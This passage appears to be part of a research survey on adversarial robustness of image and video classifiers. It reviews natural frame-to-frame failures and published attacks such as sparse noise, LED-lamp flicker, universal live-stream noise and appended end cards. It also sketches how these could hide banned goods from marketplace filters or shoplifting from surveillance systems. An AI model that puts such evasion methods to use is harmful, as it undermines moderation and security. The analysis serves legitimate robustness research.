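Gu and colleagues tested classifiers on YouTube-BoundingBoxes, which contains about 380,000 short video segments of objects in natural settings. They drew 56,209 anchor frames from separate shots, each labelled with one of 23 classes. For testing, they added the five frames before and the five after each anchor, at 15 frames a second, so the farthest neighbours were a third of a second away. They trained twelve network designs on anchor frames, each once from scratch and once after pretraining on ImageNet. The 24 models classified between 72.5% and 88.7% of the test anchors correctly.

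They then asked how often a model is right about a neighbour when it is right about the anchor. With $x$ as the anchor, $x'$ as the neighbour and $y$ as the label, the measure is

$$R=P\big(f(x')=y\mid f(x)=y\big)$$

Comparing a model's overall accuracy on anchors and neighbours would show almost no difference, because the anchors are random frames and their neighbours are, on average, just as easy to classify. The model gets an anchor right and its neighbour wrong about as often as the reverse, so the two kinds of error cancel out. The condition in the formula keeps only the first kind.

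Models failed more often on neighbours further away in time, but failures were still uncommon. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best models in this test lost about 3% in accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. More accurate models failed less often. Gu and colleagues tried several training techniques, including a form of adversarial training, with 25 settings for each. None helped all twelve model designs, and the largest gain they mention is 1.3 percentage points on a single design.

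Gu and colleagues also looked for artificial image changes that developers could use for testing when they have no video. Across the 24 models, accuracy on neighbouring frames correlated with accuracy on slightly shifted pictures (0.97) and on pictures with altered saturation (0.96) or hue (0.95). The correlation was 0.65 for random noise and −0.1 for pixelation. This suggests that a model's response to small shifts and colour changes predicts its behaviour on video fairly well. However, the models trained from scratch were all less accurate than those that started from ImageNet, so any measure that improves with accuracy would correlate highly here. The test would be more convincing within a group of equally accurate models.

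### How far apart neighbouring frames are

To compare these failures with ordinary adversarial examples, Gu and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between frames 66 milliseconds apart, using 10,000 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 255, the mean distance was 213 and the standard deviation was 49.1. They took 16 as the typical limit for an adversarial example, though researchers now mostly use 4 or 8. Only 1.6% of the pairs were within the limit of 16, presumably because almost nothing moved in those videos.

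Even a distance as large as 213 is little guide to how similar two frames look. As with the black and white picture described earlier, a one-pixel shift in a single edge is enough to produce it, such as the edge of a white collar against a dark coat.

The pairs in which a model classified the anchor correctly but the neighbour wrongly almost never lay within the limit of 16. The abstract places 99.9% of these failures outside the limit, while the main text places fewer than 0.01% inside it, which would mean more than 99.99% outside. Both statements can be true, but the sample looks too small to support such precise figures. If 3% of the 10,000 pairs failed, there were 300 failures, and a single one within the limit would be 0.33%. "Fewer than 0.01%" could then only mean that the researchers found none, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 1%.

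A proof that a model correctly classifies every image in a norm ball around the anchor frame would cover almost none of the failures that Gu and colleagues found, even if 1% of them fell inside the ball.

### Frames that people judged to be alike

Some of those failures may be due to the frames rather than the model. In a third of a second, a dog can turn its head or the camera can swing away from it, and Gu and colleagues did not have people check the frames. Shankar and colleagues had people check the frames for two new test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. The first comes from ImageNet-Vid, a collection of videos with 30 classes of object, and the second comes from the same YouTube collection that Gu and colleagues used.

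Four trained reviewers looked at 71,660 pairs, each with an anchor frame and one of its neighbours. They marked a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, if the background or blur changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time because people often miss large changes when they watch a sequence. The reviewers then went through the doubtful pairs together and kept a frame only if a strict majority considered it similar to the anchor.

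The reviewers kept about 81% of the pairs. The final sets contain 3,139 anchors, 1,109 from ImageNet-Vid and 2,030 from YouTube, with a median of 20 similar frames per anchor. The reviewers also added missing labels to 834 of the YouTube anchors, because the original collection named only one object per frame. Some of the errors in the earlier experiment may therefore have been correct labels for other objects in the frame.

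Worst-frame accuracy, which Shankar and colleagues call pm-k (for "plus or minus $k$ frames"), is the share of anchors for which the model gets every approved frame right. Let $a_i$ be one of $N$ anchors, $y_i$ its label, and $\mathcal N_k(a_i)$ the approved frames within $k$ frames before or after it, with the anchor itself included. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}k}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{b\in\mathcal N_k(a_i)}\mathbf 1\big[f(b)=y_i\big]$$

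The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $k=0$, the metric is ordinary accuracy on the anchors. Shankar and colleagues mostly used $k=10$, about a third of a second at the usual frame rates.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 67.5% of the anchors right on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but its worst-frame accuracy was 52.5%, so the test found a video-frame adversarial example for 15% of the anchors. On YTBB-Robust, the model fell from 57.0% to 43.8%. The table compares this ResNet-50 with other models from the same paper. The "kept" columns show worst-frame accuracy as a share of accuracy on the anchors.

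| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | Worst frame | Kept | YTBB-Robust, anchor | Worst frame | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 67.5% | 52.5% | 78% | 57.0% | 43.8% | 77% |
| ResNet-50, trained on corrupted pictures | 68.8% | 53.2% | 77% | 62.3% | 45.7% | 73% |
| ResNeXt-101, L-infinity adversarial training | 54.3% | 40.8% | 75% | 53.6% | 43.2% | 81% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 81% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 90% |
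| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 83% | 92.9% | 84.7% | 91% |

Shankar and colleagues considered whether video compression might cause the loss of accuracy, since it leaves faint blocks and smears in some frames. They tested models trained on pictures with noise, blur or JPEG compression (the table shows the JPEG version), and these lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary model. They also repeated the test leaving out, in turn, each of the three types of frame that video compression produces. The best model's loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust shrank from 14.6 points to between 10.2 and 14.4. Leaving out frames also gives a model fewer chances to fail, so compression probably explains less of the loss than these reductions imply.

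Most of the loss remains after human reviewers remove frames that look too different. The best model loses 14.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 8.2 on YTBB-Robust after the review, compared with 16.2 and 10.0 without it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on frames from the same video collections. It greatly improved accuracy on the anchors, especially on YouTube, where ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 91.4%. Much of this gain probably comes from the change in class labels. ImageNet has no class for "person", for instance, so an ordinary ImageNet model can label a person only as a baseball player, a bridegroom or a scuba diver. Fine-tuning helped less with consistency. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50 lost 15.0 points before fine-tuning and 15.1 after.

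The adversarially trained model lost 13.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10.4 on YTBB-Robust. (The paper's main table lists 12.4 for the first, but its appendix gives the correct difference.) These losses are smaller than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but the adversarially trained model got fewer anchors right, so it had fewer to lose. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust it kept 75% of its correct anchors, while an ordinary ResNeXt-101 kept 78% and had many more correct to begin with. With about a thousand anchors, this gap could easily be due to chance.

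Object detectors have the same problem. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, and researchers score it by mean average precision, which rewards correct boxes and penalizes false alarms. On the worst frames, three detectors lost 12.5 to 15.7 points out of 100. One labelled a fox correctly in the anchor frame but labelled it a sheep in a nearby frame. When Shankar and colleagues ignored the names and scored only the boxes, the loss was still 10.6 to 12.4 points, so the detectors were also locating objects less accurately.

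### The average frame and the worst one

Gu and colleagues found a loss of about 3%, while Shankar and colleagues found losses of about 15 points even after removing the most difficult frames. The results differ mainly because the first group measured the chance of failing on a particular neighbour, and the second group measured the chance of failing on at least one of twenty.

Suppose that a model is right about an anchor and then fails on each of 20 neighbours with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets all of them right with probability $(1-p)^{20}$. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust,

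$$67.5\%\times(1-p)^{20}=52.5\%$$

which gives $p\approx1.25\%$. On this assumption, a model that is right about 98.75% of the neighbours would still lose 15 points. On YTBB-Robust the same calculation gives about 1.3%.

The independence assumption is certainly too simple, because neighbouring frames look alike and a model that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the other. Without that assumption, the figures only give a range for the average failure rate. ResNet-50 failed on at least one neighbour for 22% of the anchors it had got right. The average failure rate would be 1.1% if each of these anchors had one misclassified neighbour out of 20, and 22% if all 20 were misclassified.

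A rough comparison of the two papers suggests that errors come in runs. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 misclassified at least one neighbouring frame for about 10% of the YouTube anchors it got right. If its average failure rate was about 3%, as in the earlier experiment, then an average of about six of the 20 neighbours were wrong whenever any were. Independent errors would have given an average of barely more than one. The models and frames differed, and Gu and colleagues' frames had not been reviewed, so six is probably too high.

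Shifman and Weiss used small realistic shifts of photographs instead of video frames. On the same photographs, they measured how often a random shift changed the label and how often an attacker who could choose the shift would change it.

| Model | Random shift, 1 pixel | Chosen shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, 9 pixels | Chosen shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 6% | 15% | 9% | 35% |
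| DINOv2 | 2% | 7% | 4% | 16% |

These errors are not independent either. A one-pixel shift changes OpenCLIP's label 5.6% of the time. If the four possible directions failed independently, an attacker who could choose among them would succeed on about 20% of the photographs. The actual figure is 15%, because some photographs are fragile in several directions and others in none. The attacker's advantage also grows when there are more shifts to choose from. Going from one pixel to nine less than doubled OpenCLIP's failure rate for random shifts but more than doubled it for chosen ones.

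Worst-frame accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy on the anchors, so the drop is not evidence that the neighbouring frames are harder than the anchors, which were picked at random. A "best-frame accuracy", which counted an anchor as correct if the classifier got any of its frames right, would rise for the same reason.

### Why a tiny movement can change the answer

Before either group built its test, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network's score for the correct class could drop sharply between nearly identical video frames, such as frames of an otter moving very slightly. They then studied a simpler case, in which a still photograph shifts by one pixel.

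They applied the same kind of one-pixel shift to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without searching for a harmful one. When they shifted the crop window, the predictions of three standard networks changed 6% to 7% of the time. When they instead shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the predictions changed 18% to 20% of the time. In the worst cases, the rate was close to 30%.

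This is surprising because these networks apply the same local pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, so moving a pattern should only move the response. But the networks discard most of the positions along the way to save computation. Azulay and Weiss illustrate this with a row of seven positions in which a detector responds to one part of an object, such as an eye.

| Step | Eye at position 4 | Eye at position 3 |
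|---|---|---|
| Response of the detector | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second position | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| Values above 5 only | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |

If the network kept every second position of the first row without blurring, it would miss the eye in the left-hand column and detect it in the right-hand one. Blurring first spreads the response out, so both columns still add up to 8 after the network discards half the positions. But networks also apply steps that suppress weak responses, and one such step makes the columns differ again, with totals of 0 and 6, although the eye has moved by only one position.

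A deep network discards positions several times. One of the networks tested ultimately kept only every sixtieth position in each direction, so its response is guaranteed to stay the same for only one shift in 3,600. In a video, the parts of an object also move by different amounts, so some can land on kept positions while others land on discarded ones.

Networks could still learn to ignore small shifts, since they are usually trained on randomly cropped pictures. Azulay and Weiss found that they do, but mainly for pictures like those in the training set. ImageNet is full of well-composed photographs, and nearly all of its Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in close-up with the face in the middle. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the network's answer on the most typical photographs, but changed it almost 30% of the time on the least typical ones.

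Video frames are often less typical. A filmed dog is often at the edge of the picture, far away or half turned, and nobody composed each frame. This would explain why ImageNet models are unsteady on video, and why ResNet-50 kept more of its correct anchors after fine-tuning on video frames. The evidence is indirect, because fine-tuning also taught the model the right classes.

Azulay and Weiss concluded that newer networks are more sensitive to shifts than older ones, but Gu and colleagues found that more accurate networks are less sensitive. Gu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the black background in Azulay and Weiss's test pictures, which makes the pictures unlike anything in training. Azulay and Weiss's own results support this explanation, since the networks became steadier as the embedded picture approached its normal size. Gu and colleagues' finding seems more relevant to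 video, because video has no black surround.

### Models tested since 2019

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models on many test sets, including both video sets. Since more accurate models usually have higher worst-frame accuracy too, they separated the two effects. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ordinary model's worst-frame accuracy from its accuracy on the anchors, and defined a model's effective robustness as

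$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{worst}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{anchor}})$$

A model with $\rho=0$ does as well on the worst frames as an ordinary model of the same accuracy would.

Most methods for making models robust left $\rho$ near zero. Adversarial training within a norm bound was an exception, with an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, although it did not help against colour shifts and rotations. Adversarially trained models were steadier than ordinary models of equal accuracy, but the training also made them less accurate. On the worst frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points less accurate on YTBB-Robust, so the ordinary version would have been the better choice.

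Of the models trained on much more data, only Noisy Student combined high accuracy with a clear gain in effective robustness. This image classifier was trained using 300 million additional images. Its $\rho$ was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust.

Another approach is to learn from video. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50, which they called VITO, to produce similar representations for different frames of the same clip, up to 2.56 seconds apart. They collected clips whose titles mentioned an ImageNet class and kept only those in which a classifier found the object. VITO correctly classified 70.6% of the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 57.2% on the worst frames, compared with 67.7% and 52.4% for the same network trained on ImageNet labels.

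Two earlier models trained on video did much worse, with 36.5% and 30.1% on the worst frames, so video alone does not account for this result. Parthasarathy and colleagues credit their more careful selection of clips, among other things. Shankar and colleagues picked the anchors at random, so Parthasarathy and colleagues are not quite right to describe the anchor as the cleanest frame. Nor are they quite right that recognition becomes harder as time passes, since the second score comes from the worst frame, whenever it occurs.

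The highest scores come from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP. The table shows two versions of CLIP: the usual one, which compares pictures with class names, and one with a simple classifier fitted on top using ImageNet's classes. FixResNeXt was one of the best ImageNet classifiers of the time.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | Worst frame | Kept | YTBB-Robust, anchor | Worst frame | Kept |
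|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixResNeXt | 85.8% | 72.2% | 84% | 68.9% | 57.7% | 84% |
| Noisy Student | 88.0% | 82.1% | 93% | 67.7% | 63.5% | 94% |
| CLIP with ImageNet classes | 89.1% | 77.2% | 87% | 68.7% | 63.1% | 92% |
| CLIP with the test set's class names | 95.3% | 89.2% | 94% | 95.2% | 88.5% | 93% |

CLIP's lead over the other models on YTBB-Robust is mostly due to the class names. With ImageNet's classes, it got 68.7% of the anchors right, about the same as the others. With the test set's own class names, which include "person", it got 95.2%. According to the paper, the gain from custom names is concentrated in the few test sets whose classes do not match ImageNet's.

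CLIP was no steadier from frame to frame than Noisy Student. For about 93% to 94% of the anchor frames they classified correctly, both models also got every neighbour that reviewers considered similar right, so they failed on at least one such neighbour for about one correct anchor in 15. If errors were independent, CLIP's failure rate would be about 0.35% per neighbour, roughly a quarter of the rate for the ordinary ResNet-50.

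*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) again includes both video sets and finds that CLIP models have better effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural pictures, though generally not on artificially altered ones. No results from 2025 or 2026 on either video set seem to be available, so it is unknown how often current models fail in this way. They may do considerably better than CLIP did in 2021, but one-pixel shifts can still change DINOv2's answers, so the problem may remain.

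Recent research on video tends not to test whether models classify neighbouring frames correctly. *What's the Catch?* (2026) compares vision-language models with people at noticing that two frames of a sequence have been swapped. The models stayed close to chance, in most cases even when the swapped frames looked quite different. This shows that they have trouble with the order of events, but a model could fail this test completely and still name the object in every frame.

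### Choosing a frame as an attack

Video-frame adversarial examples occur naturally, and an attacker can deliberately select one. A seller of banned goods could film an item for a few seconds, run the frames through a classifier and upload one that it gets wrong as the product photograph. The picture is unedited, so neither a person nor a program can find traces of tampering. This is Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack, using a video camera to collect unaltered pictures with little effort.

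Worst-frame accuracy probably understates the danger from an attacker who picks a still image, because such an attacker has more freedom than the test sets allow. The reviewers removed frames that looked different from the anchor to make sure that the model was at fault, but the seller can use any frame in which buyers can see the product. The median video in ImageNet-Vid lasts 12 seconds at about 29 frames a second, which gives the seller about 350 frames to choose from instead of 20. The seller can also film the item again from a new angle.

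The seller does need to know which frame will work. Instead of trying many frames on the marketplace itself, the seller could search on substitute models and hope that the frame transfers. Shankar and colleagues provide some evidence that it would. For each anchor, they chose the neighbour that most of their models got wrong and tested every model on that same frame. Accuracy fell substantially, though less than when they tested each model on its own worst frame.

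A chosen frame may also be unreliable as an attack. If a tiny movement made the model misclassify the frame, the resizing and compression that a website applies to uploads may make the model classify it correctly again. A careful attacker would therefore pick a frame from the middle of a run of errors. None of the documented evasions described earlier involved choosing frames, but that is only weak evidence that attackers don't use the method, because it would leave little trace.

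By contrast, a banned visitor who has to pass a live camera can choose when to walk through the door but not which frame the system will examine. If the system checks every frame and raises the alarm at any match, the visitor needs it to fail on all of them. The pirate has the same problem, because viewers want the whole boxing match and the copyright filter can examine all of it. Either of them would have to change something that persists from frame to frame, such as a disguise or a crop, or alter the video specifically to fool a system that classifies whole clips.

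A self-driving car usually faces no adversary, and the question is how often a wrong frame does harm. At 30 frames a second, a failure rate of 1.25% would produce a wrong answer about every 2.7 seconds. Shankar and colleagues stress that such systems need answers that are reliable and fast. A car could use the majority answer over five frames, which would add a little over a tenth of a second. If errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about once in 50,000 votes. But if errors come in runs of six frames, the majority could be wrong for a whole run.

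Neither measure distinguishes these two cases. Worst-frame accuracy is the same whether a model fails on one neighbour or on all twenty, and the average failure rate is the same whether the errors are scattered over many videos or concentrated in a few. An engineer would need to know how long the runs of errors are. Neither paper reports this, though the frame-by-frame predictions behind both would show it.

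## Attacks made for systems that classify whole videos

A photograph of a hand on a door handle doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing. Systems that recognize actions therefore process many frames together and give one label to the whole clip. This should make them harder to fool with a single bad frame, such as one of the unaltered frames that image classifiers get wrong. But it also lets attackers choose which frames to change and how the change develops over time.

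### How a classifier combines frames

The simplest video classifiers run an image network on every frame and average the scores. If the correct label leads the highest-scoring wrong label by an average of $m$ over a clip of $T$ frames, an attacker who changes only one frame has to lower the lead in that frame by more than $Tm$, or $40m$ for a 40-frame clip.

Other classifiers have a memory. A recurrent network reads the frames in order and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one:

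$$h_t=g\big(h_{t-1},\,\phi(x_t)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x_t)$ is an image network's description of frame $t$. Changing the first frame alters $h_1$, which alters $h_2$, and so on, so the attacker can affect how the network processes later frames without changing them.

A third design uses pattern detectors that span several frames as well as several pixels, so they can respond directly to movement. C3D, a widely used example, takes 16 frames at a time. I3D, a later network, took 90 in the main experiment below. On live video, such a network labels one clip, then another that starts slightly later, and so on.

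Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, used a recurrent network's memory to attack it through a few frames. They added faint noise $E$ to videos from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 actions, and penalized the noise by

$$\|E\|_{2,1}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|E_t\|_2$$

where $E_t$ is the noise in frame $t$. Noise with an L2 norm of 1 in each of four frames costs 4. Noise with a norm of 2 in a single frame has the same overall L2 norm but costs only 2, so the search tends to put the noise in few frames. Wei and colleagues also ran versions in which they allowed noise only in the first few frames of a 40-frame clip.

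| Frames changed, out of 40 | Videos misclassified | Average strength of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Changing one frame was enough to fool the classifier on most videos, but the noise had to be about 28 times as strong as when the attack could use every frame. Wei and colleagues say that people still could not see the noise, but they report no test of this with people.

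The network's memory probably explains much of this. When the attack changed the first 20 frames, noise computed for a recurrent network fooled other recurrent networks 82% to 97% of the time, but fooled a classifier that averages its frames only 67% to 77% of the time. The effect also fades, and in one example the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

Single-frame attacks can also work against networks that are not recurrent. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% against I3D after changing one frame. The attack searches for the most influential frames, slightly distorts their shapes and adds noise. It measures the quality of the result with an automated similarity score instead of a norm.

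### One colour offset per frame

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, instead changed every frame. Their attack adds one amount of red, one of green and one of blue to all the pixels of a frame, which makes the frame a little brighter, darker or more tinted. The amounts differ from frame to frame, so the video flickers. For a 90-frame clip, the attack has 270 numbers to set, compared with about 13.5 million for an attack that could change each pixel separately.

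Write $\delta_t$ for the three offsets in frame $t$, $F$ for the classifier, and $X_n$ and $y_n$ for the videos and their correct labels. The attack looks for the pattern that solves

$$\min_\delta\;\lambda\big(\beta_1D_1(\delta)+\beta_2D_2(\delta)\big)+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(X_n+\delta),\,y_n\big)$$

The last term is low when a wrong label leads the correct one by a set margin. The other two terms are penalties that are meant to make the flicker less visible:

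$$D_1=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2,\qquad D_2=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_t\Big(\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|_2^2+\|\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}\|_2^2\Big)$$

$D_1$ penalizes strong offsets, and $D_2$ penalizes fast changes, including sudden changes of direction. For example, suppose the offsets for a single colour repeat every four frames. The patterns +2, −2, +2, −2 and +2, +2, −2, −2 are equally strong, with an average squared offset of 4. But $D_2$, averaged over the frames, is 80 for the first and 24 for the second, because the second changes half as often.

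The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the relative importance of the two penalties. Pony and colleagues compared the two extremes on a video of somebody juggling. When they penalized only strength, the average offset was 2.97% of the full colour range. When they penalized only speed, it was 7.45%. Judging by eye, they found the slower flicker harder to notice, even though it changed the pixel values more.

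They tested the attack on Kinetics-400, a collection of about 275,000 videos of 400 human actions, and left out videos that the network already misclassified. The table gives the results for I3D.

| Pattern computed for | Videos misclassified | Average offset, share of colour range |
|---|---|---|
| One particular video | 100% | 1.0% |
| All videos of one action | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| All videos | 93.0% | 15.5% |
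| All videos, starting at any frame | 83.1% | 18.0% |

An attacker who knows the video in advance needs an average offset of only about 2.5 steps out of 255. An attacker who uses a single pattern for all videos needs about 40 steps, which is five times the usual L-infinity limit for small images, and people can see it.

The last row matters for live video, where the attacker cannot know which frame the classifier will start a clip on. If a pattern ABC repeats as ABCABC, the classifier may read ABC, BCA or CAB. Pony and colleagues therefore shifted the pattern by a random number of frames at each step of the search, so it had to work from any starting point. This lowered the success rate by ten points even though the pattern was slightly stronger.

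### How much of the effect comes from the pattern

Any strong flicker might confuse a classifier, so Pony and colleagues also tried random flickers. In this comparison, they limited the L-infinity norm of the offsets to a fixed share of the colour range. The table shows how many videos I3D misclassified.

| Largest offset allowed | Random flicker | Computed offsets in shuffled order | Computed flicker |
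|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (13 steps of 255) | 12.2% | 11.9% | 26.2% |
| 10% (26 steps) | 23.6% | 22.9% | 58.4% |
| 15% (38 steps) | 34.2% | 29.3% | 78.1% |
| 20% (51 steps) | 48.0% | 42.0% | 93.0% |

The shuffled version uses the same offsets as the computed flicker but mixes them up across frames and colours. It did no better than random flicker, so the attack depends on how the offsets are arranged, not just on their size. Random flicker at the highest strength still fooled I3D on nearly half of the videos, so a faulty lamp or a badly adjusted camera might cause errors without any attacker.

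The attack's transfer between networks is also less impressive when compared with random flicker. Pony and colleagues computed patterns on three smaller networks, which read 16 frames at a time, and tried each pattern on the other two. At the highest strength, the patterns fooled an unseen network on 56% to 75% of videos. The best random flicker, which requires no network, fooled the same three on 42% to 58%.

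The flicker is a lighting change because each frame, on its own, is an ordinary picture in slightly different light. It is also an attack on consecutive frames, because the harmful pattern exists only in the sequence. The flicker varies over time and has no shape within a frame, unlike the coloured triangle that Zhao and colleagues projected onto objects, which had a shape and stayed the same over time. Because nothing moves, a guarantee that covered only motion between frames would not apply to the flicker.

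It is less clear whether this makes the attack semantic. People can name the attribute and, at full strength, see it change, but the 270 numbers could still contain a computed code that no one could describe in words. Qiu and colleagues' face edits had the same problem, except that the code was spread over the picture instead of over time.

### A lamp in a room

Pony and colleagues then produced the flicker with a real lamp. A person performed actions in a room lit by a colour-changing LED bulb, which a computer controlled over Wi-Fi. According to the paper's 2020 preprint, the camera recorded 25 frames a second, and I3D labelled the latest 90 frames twice a second. Because a lamp can only add light, the researchers kept the bulb at about half brightness and raised and lowered the brightness from there. They also corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's.

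In one version of the test, the researchers filmed the scene in steady light, computed a pattern for that recording, and then played the pattern in a similar scene, with the person standing in a different place and wearing different clothes. I3D recognized "ironing" while the light was steady and switched to "drawing" after the flicker began. The change took a few seconds because the classifier's 90-frame clip covers 3.6 seconds and still contained frames from before the attack. In the other version, they used one pattern meant for any scene and any action, and the flicker was plainly visible.

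The evidence from the room is a set of example videos, with no overall success rate. They show that the attack can work with a cheap bulb, but not how often it would work in other rooms. Daylight or a second lamp would weaken the flicker, and the attacker needs full access to the classifier or a copy of it.

An attacker who controls the lighting could switch it off instead of making it flicker. Pony and colleagues reply that nobody may be watching, or that a person who sees the flicker may not suspect an attack. This is plausible, since lamps do flicker and a dark room might trigger an alarm. But a guard who thinks the bulb is faulty may still have it replaced.

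### Noise for live streams

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, considered an attacker who can alter the video on its way from the camera to the classifier. The attacker knows the classifier but not what the camera will record, so they have to prepare noise in advance that works on any video. The noise should also hide only one action. An attacker who wants to hide shoplifting, for example, needs the other labels to stay correct, because staff would soon notice if the shop's system mislabelled everything customers did.

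Let $A$ be the videos of the action to hide and $B$ the videos of all other actions. $Q_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label $y$, and $p_o$ is the noise pattern $p$ shifted by $o$ frames. The attack minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{x\in A}-\log\big(1-Q_{y}(x+p_o)\big)+\sum_{x\in B}-\log Q_{y}(x+p_o)$$

for random shifts $o$. The first sum is small when the classifier fails to recognize the hidden action, and the second is small when it still recognizes the others. Pony and colleagues later used the same kind of random shift.

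Li and colleagues showed why the shift is necessary by computing ordinary attack noise for the same frame at different positions in a 16-frame clip. The correlation between the noise for positions 5 and 9 was only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Noise computed for one starting frame therefore does not suit a clip that starts a few frames later.

Their noise changed each value by at most 10 steps out of 255. It made C3D misclassify the chosen action more than 80% of the time on UCF101 and on a collection of hand gesture videos, while C3D remained fairly accurate on other actions.

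*Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations against Real-time Video Classification Systems* also tests a single frame of noise repeated throughout the video. According to the slides for the 2019 conference talk, this worked about as well for hiding "apply lipstick" and a gesture of sliding the hand to the right. It worked less well for "shaking hand", which has no similar gesture in the collection. Sliding the hand resembles sliding two fingers, so the attack hardly has to change how the movement looks over time.

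*Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents U3D, an attack that does not require knowledge of the classifier. U3D generates noise with formulas used in computer graphics to draw natural-looking textures. A few numbers determine how the texture varies across the picture and from frame to frame. The attack tunes these numbers on a public substitute network so that the noise changes the network's internal description of a video as much as possible. It also includes random time shifts and keeps the noise within an L-infinity limit.

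The noise mostly changes pixel values by at most 10 out of 255, and generating it takes about 0.015 seconds per frame, fast enough for live video. Xie and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often than earlier attacks of this type and makes smaller changes.

An attacker with this much control over a stream could replace it with old footage instead. Xie and colleagues argue that this would fail because the attacker cannot predict the cars, people and weather in a car park, so security staff would notice that the picture did not match the scene. Their argument is convincing for a busy car park, but much less so for an empty corridor at night.

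### Frames added at the end

Uploaded videos often end with a card that thanks people for watching. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019), Chen, Xie and colleagues added such a card to short clips and put computed noise only on the card, leaving the original frames untouched. In their illustration, adding the plain card left the label "bench press" unchanged, but adding the card with noise changed it to "surfing".

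With noise computed separately for each video, the attack fooled six classifiers on 95.1% to 100% of the UCF101 videos they had classified correctly. However, the original clips were only 24 frames long, or about a second, and the classifiers processed 28 frames, including the closing card. A closing card takes up a far smaller share of a real upload, and it would not affect a classifier that processes only the opening.

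Chen, Xie and colleagues also claim that the attack transfers well between classifiers, but their results vary too much to support this. They computed noise on five of the classifiers and tried it on the sixth, leaving out each classifier in turn. The success rate on the unseen classifier ranged from 2.0% to 77.6%.

A norm bound does not fit this attack well. The researchers penalized the L-infinity norm of the noise on the card, but the card itself has no counterpart in the original video to measure a distance from. The table compares this attack with the others.

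| Attack | What it uses in time | Key number | Norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, sparse noise | A few early frames that affect later ones | 59.7% fooled by changing 1 of 40 frames | Penalty on size, no fixed limit |
| Li and colleagues, live streams | A repeating pattern that works from any start | Over 80% of the hidden action missed | Yes, 10 steps of 255 |
| Chen, Xie and colleagues, added frames | The end of the clip | 95.1% to 100% fooled | Penalty on the noise, none on the card |
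| Pony and colleagues, flicker | Changes of light between frames | 93% fooled by one pattern | Penalties, or a limit of 13 to 51 steps |
| Xie and colleagues, U3D | A texture that varies over time | 0.015 seconds per frame | Yes, mostly within 10 steps |

U3D and the attack on live streams are ordinary small-noise attacks with a time dimension. The sparse noise is similar, although it is not guaranteed to stay small. Only the flicker and the added card make changes that viewers could describe.

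The card would suit someone who uploads videos, because it doesn't spoil the content and looks normal on most websites. It would not help the pirate with the boxing match, since a copyright filter can still recognize the match in the untouched frames.

### Models that read only a sample of frames

Newer systems often use a vision-language model to summarize a video or answer questions about it. Processing every frame would take too much computation, so many of these models process only 8, 16 or 32 frames, spaced evenly across the video. For a two-minute video, 16 frames is about one every eight seconds.

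Reading only 16 frames probably weakens the attacks above. A single altered frame in a two-minute video at 30 frames a second has less than a 1% chance of being among them. A computed flicker would reach the model as a few scattered tints, much like the shuffled pattern that did no better than chance. But anything between two sampled frames never reaches the model, though a person watching the video may see it clearly.

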